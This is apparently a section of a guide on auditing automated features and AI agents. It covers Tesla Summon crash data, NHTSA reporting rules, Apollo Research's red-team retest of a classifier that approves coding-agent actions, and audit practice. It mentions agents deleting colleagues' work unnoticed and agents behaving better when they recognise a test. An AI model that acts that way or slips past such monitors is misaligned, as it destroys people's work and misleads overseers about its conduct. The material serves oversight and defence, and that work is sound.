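Chance variation in a count of 159 is only about 16% either way, but the rate differs by a factor of 2.5 depending on which of the two session totals is used.

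The number of incidents is also uncertain, because it came from complaints to Tesla and NHTSA. An owner who scraped their own bumper may not have complained to either. If only a quarter of incidents led to a complaint, 5 million sessions would mean about one incident per 7,900 sessions.

Sessions are a better measure of exposure than distance here, because most of the incidents happened early in a session. Tesla could halve the incident rate per kilometre by having the car make longer trips, without making the first manoeuvre any safer.

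### How a reporting rule can miss a feature

A standing NHTSA order requires certain companies to report crashes involving driving automation. When the agency opened its Summon investigation in January 2025, its *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025) noted that Tesla had reported no Summon crashes under the order. The order covers only "publicly accessible roads", a term it does not define, while Tesla intends Summon for private car parks and driveways. NHTSA did not accuse Tesla of breaking the order.

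The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Late or false reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. What a company has to report depends on the SAE level:

| What happened | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
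|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needed a tow | No report for this alone | Report within five days |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | No report for this alone | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report for this alone | Report by the 15th of the next month |

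None of Summon's 97 known crashes would meet the Level 2 reporting thresholds, even if they had all happened on public roads. If Summon were a Level 4 feature, hitting a bollard on a public road would require a monthly report. Whether a crash must be reported can therefore depend on how the company classifies the feature. NHTSA found that under earlier versions of the order, some companies had reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa.

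In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep these rules for now. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that reports of minor damage had rarely helped its investigations, and that Levels 3 to 5 need broader reporting because no driver is involved. NHTSA declined to collect mileage because the order is an early-warning system, not a tool for comparing technologies, though it can still ask for mileage in an investigation. It also declined to require independent verification because that would delay reports. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

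These are sensible choices for an agency that expects about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports a year, but they also mean that a lack of reports is no evidence that a low-speed parking feature is safe. A company's incident policy can have the same gap. If staff report only outages that affect customers, an AI agent could delete colleagues' work every week without being counted. The auditor can check for this by taking each feature's most likely failure and asking whether the policy would require anyone to report it.

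### Apollo Research's retest of auto mode

Apollo Research's two-week test of auto mode is a good model for outside testing because it checked whether Anthropic's fixes worked on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists three kinds of test: failures of varying severity inserted into real coding sessions, existing benchmarks, and tests that ran live. The work with Anthropic then went as follows:

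1. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, with recommendations.
2. Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public.
3. Apollo tested the new version on a held-out set, which Anthropic never had access to.

Without the held-out set, Anthropic might have fixed only the examples it received. The classifier caught about half of the new attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. According to Anthropic, the classifier's miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

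The attacks a fix newly misses are worth reporting along with those it newly catches, because reporting only the gains makes the fix look better than it is. For example, if 120 of 1,000 attacks were initially missed, a fix that caught half of them would leave 60 misses. If it also missed 2% of the 880 attacks that were previously caught, that would add about 18, for a total of 78.

The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% includes the attacks that Apollo had shared, so the rate on the held-out set alone would be a fairer measure. The companies published neither that rate nor the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. They also did not report whether the new version blocked more harmless actions, which matters because a classifier can miss fewer attacks by blocking more actions of every kind.

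### When to repeat the audit

Apollo Research expects to test again when a developer releases a new version of its monitor or when the underlying models become riskier. Developers can update a monitor without releasing a new model, so a company that retests only after model announcements could miss a change in the classifier that approves its agents' actions.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
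| New model | Tests of the agent's behaviour and the classifier; start a new count of clean uses |
| New classifier | Tests on dangerous and harmless actions, including some the developer has not seen |
| New tool, login or connected service | The inventory entry, the harm ratings and the enforcement tests |
| New default mode | A check of settings on people's machines, the enforcement tests and the analysis of approval times |

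Claude Code logs which model handled each request, and for subagents it also records whether the model changed partway through. A company can set an alert for any model name that hasn't appeared before, which is more reliable than relying on someone to read every release note.

A classifier that missed 9 of 52 cases before an update and 4 of 52 different cases afterward may not have improved, because a difference of that size in such small samples could easily be chance. Rerunning the original cases shows exactly which results changed. The auditor also needs new cases, because the developer may have used the old ones to improve the classifier.

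### Who can carry out the audit

A company's own staff are best placed to check settings, logs and working habits, but the auditor should not be the person who owns the feature or chose its oversight, since a bad result would reflect on their work.

Outside testers can bring cases the developer has never seen, and they have less reason to overlook a failure. But the developer usually decides which systems they can test, and may decide what to publish. Apollo also sells monitoring software for AI agents and invites developers to commission similar tests, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such work is useful. That is a reason to want the numbers underlying its findings, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

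Regulators can demand information that nobody else can get, such as the Tesla data behind most of the known Summon incidents. But the Summon investigation took almost 15 months, which is too slow for software that changes every few weeks, so regulators are more useful for checking whether a company's own audits work than for auditing every update.

### Privacy, vendor data and recognisable tests

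The logs an auditor most wants can contain passwords, customer records and private messages. Claude Code leaves prompts and command details out of its logs by default, and Anthropic advises companies to include command details only if their monitoring system is approved to hold such content. Cowork's records always include the user's email address. A company could limit detailed logging to environments where agents do risky work and keep only basic records elsewhere.

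Approval times also measure how employees work. If managers use them to judge individuals, employees may learn to wait ten seconds before clicking, which would improve the figures without improving the reviews. Reporting the times by team and using them to improve the prompts gives employees less reason to do this.

Customers can log their own use of a product, but the vendor holds the figures for everyone else and may not publish them. Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode, for example, omits session counts. A large customer could ask in its contract for the number of uses and known incidents for each feature, broken down by software version, because it needs both numbers to calculate an incident rate.

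An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary work. Apollo partly avoided this problem by inserting dangerous actions into real sessions, so the classifier had to judge them whether or not the agent would have chosen them. But this doesn't measure how often the agent would attempt something dangerous on its own, so the auditor also needs records of ordinary use. Tests of access limits are least affected, because a missing permission stops the agent whether or not it suspects a test.
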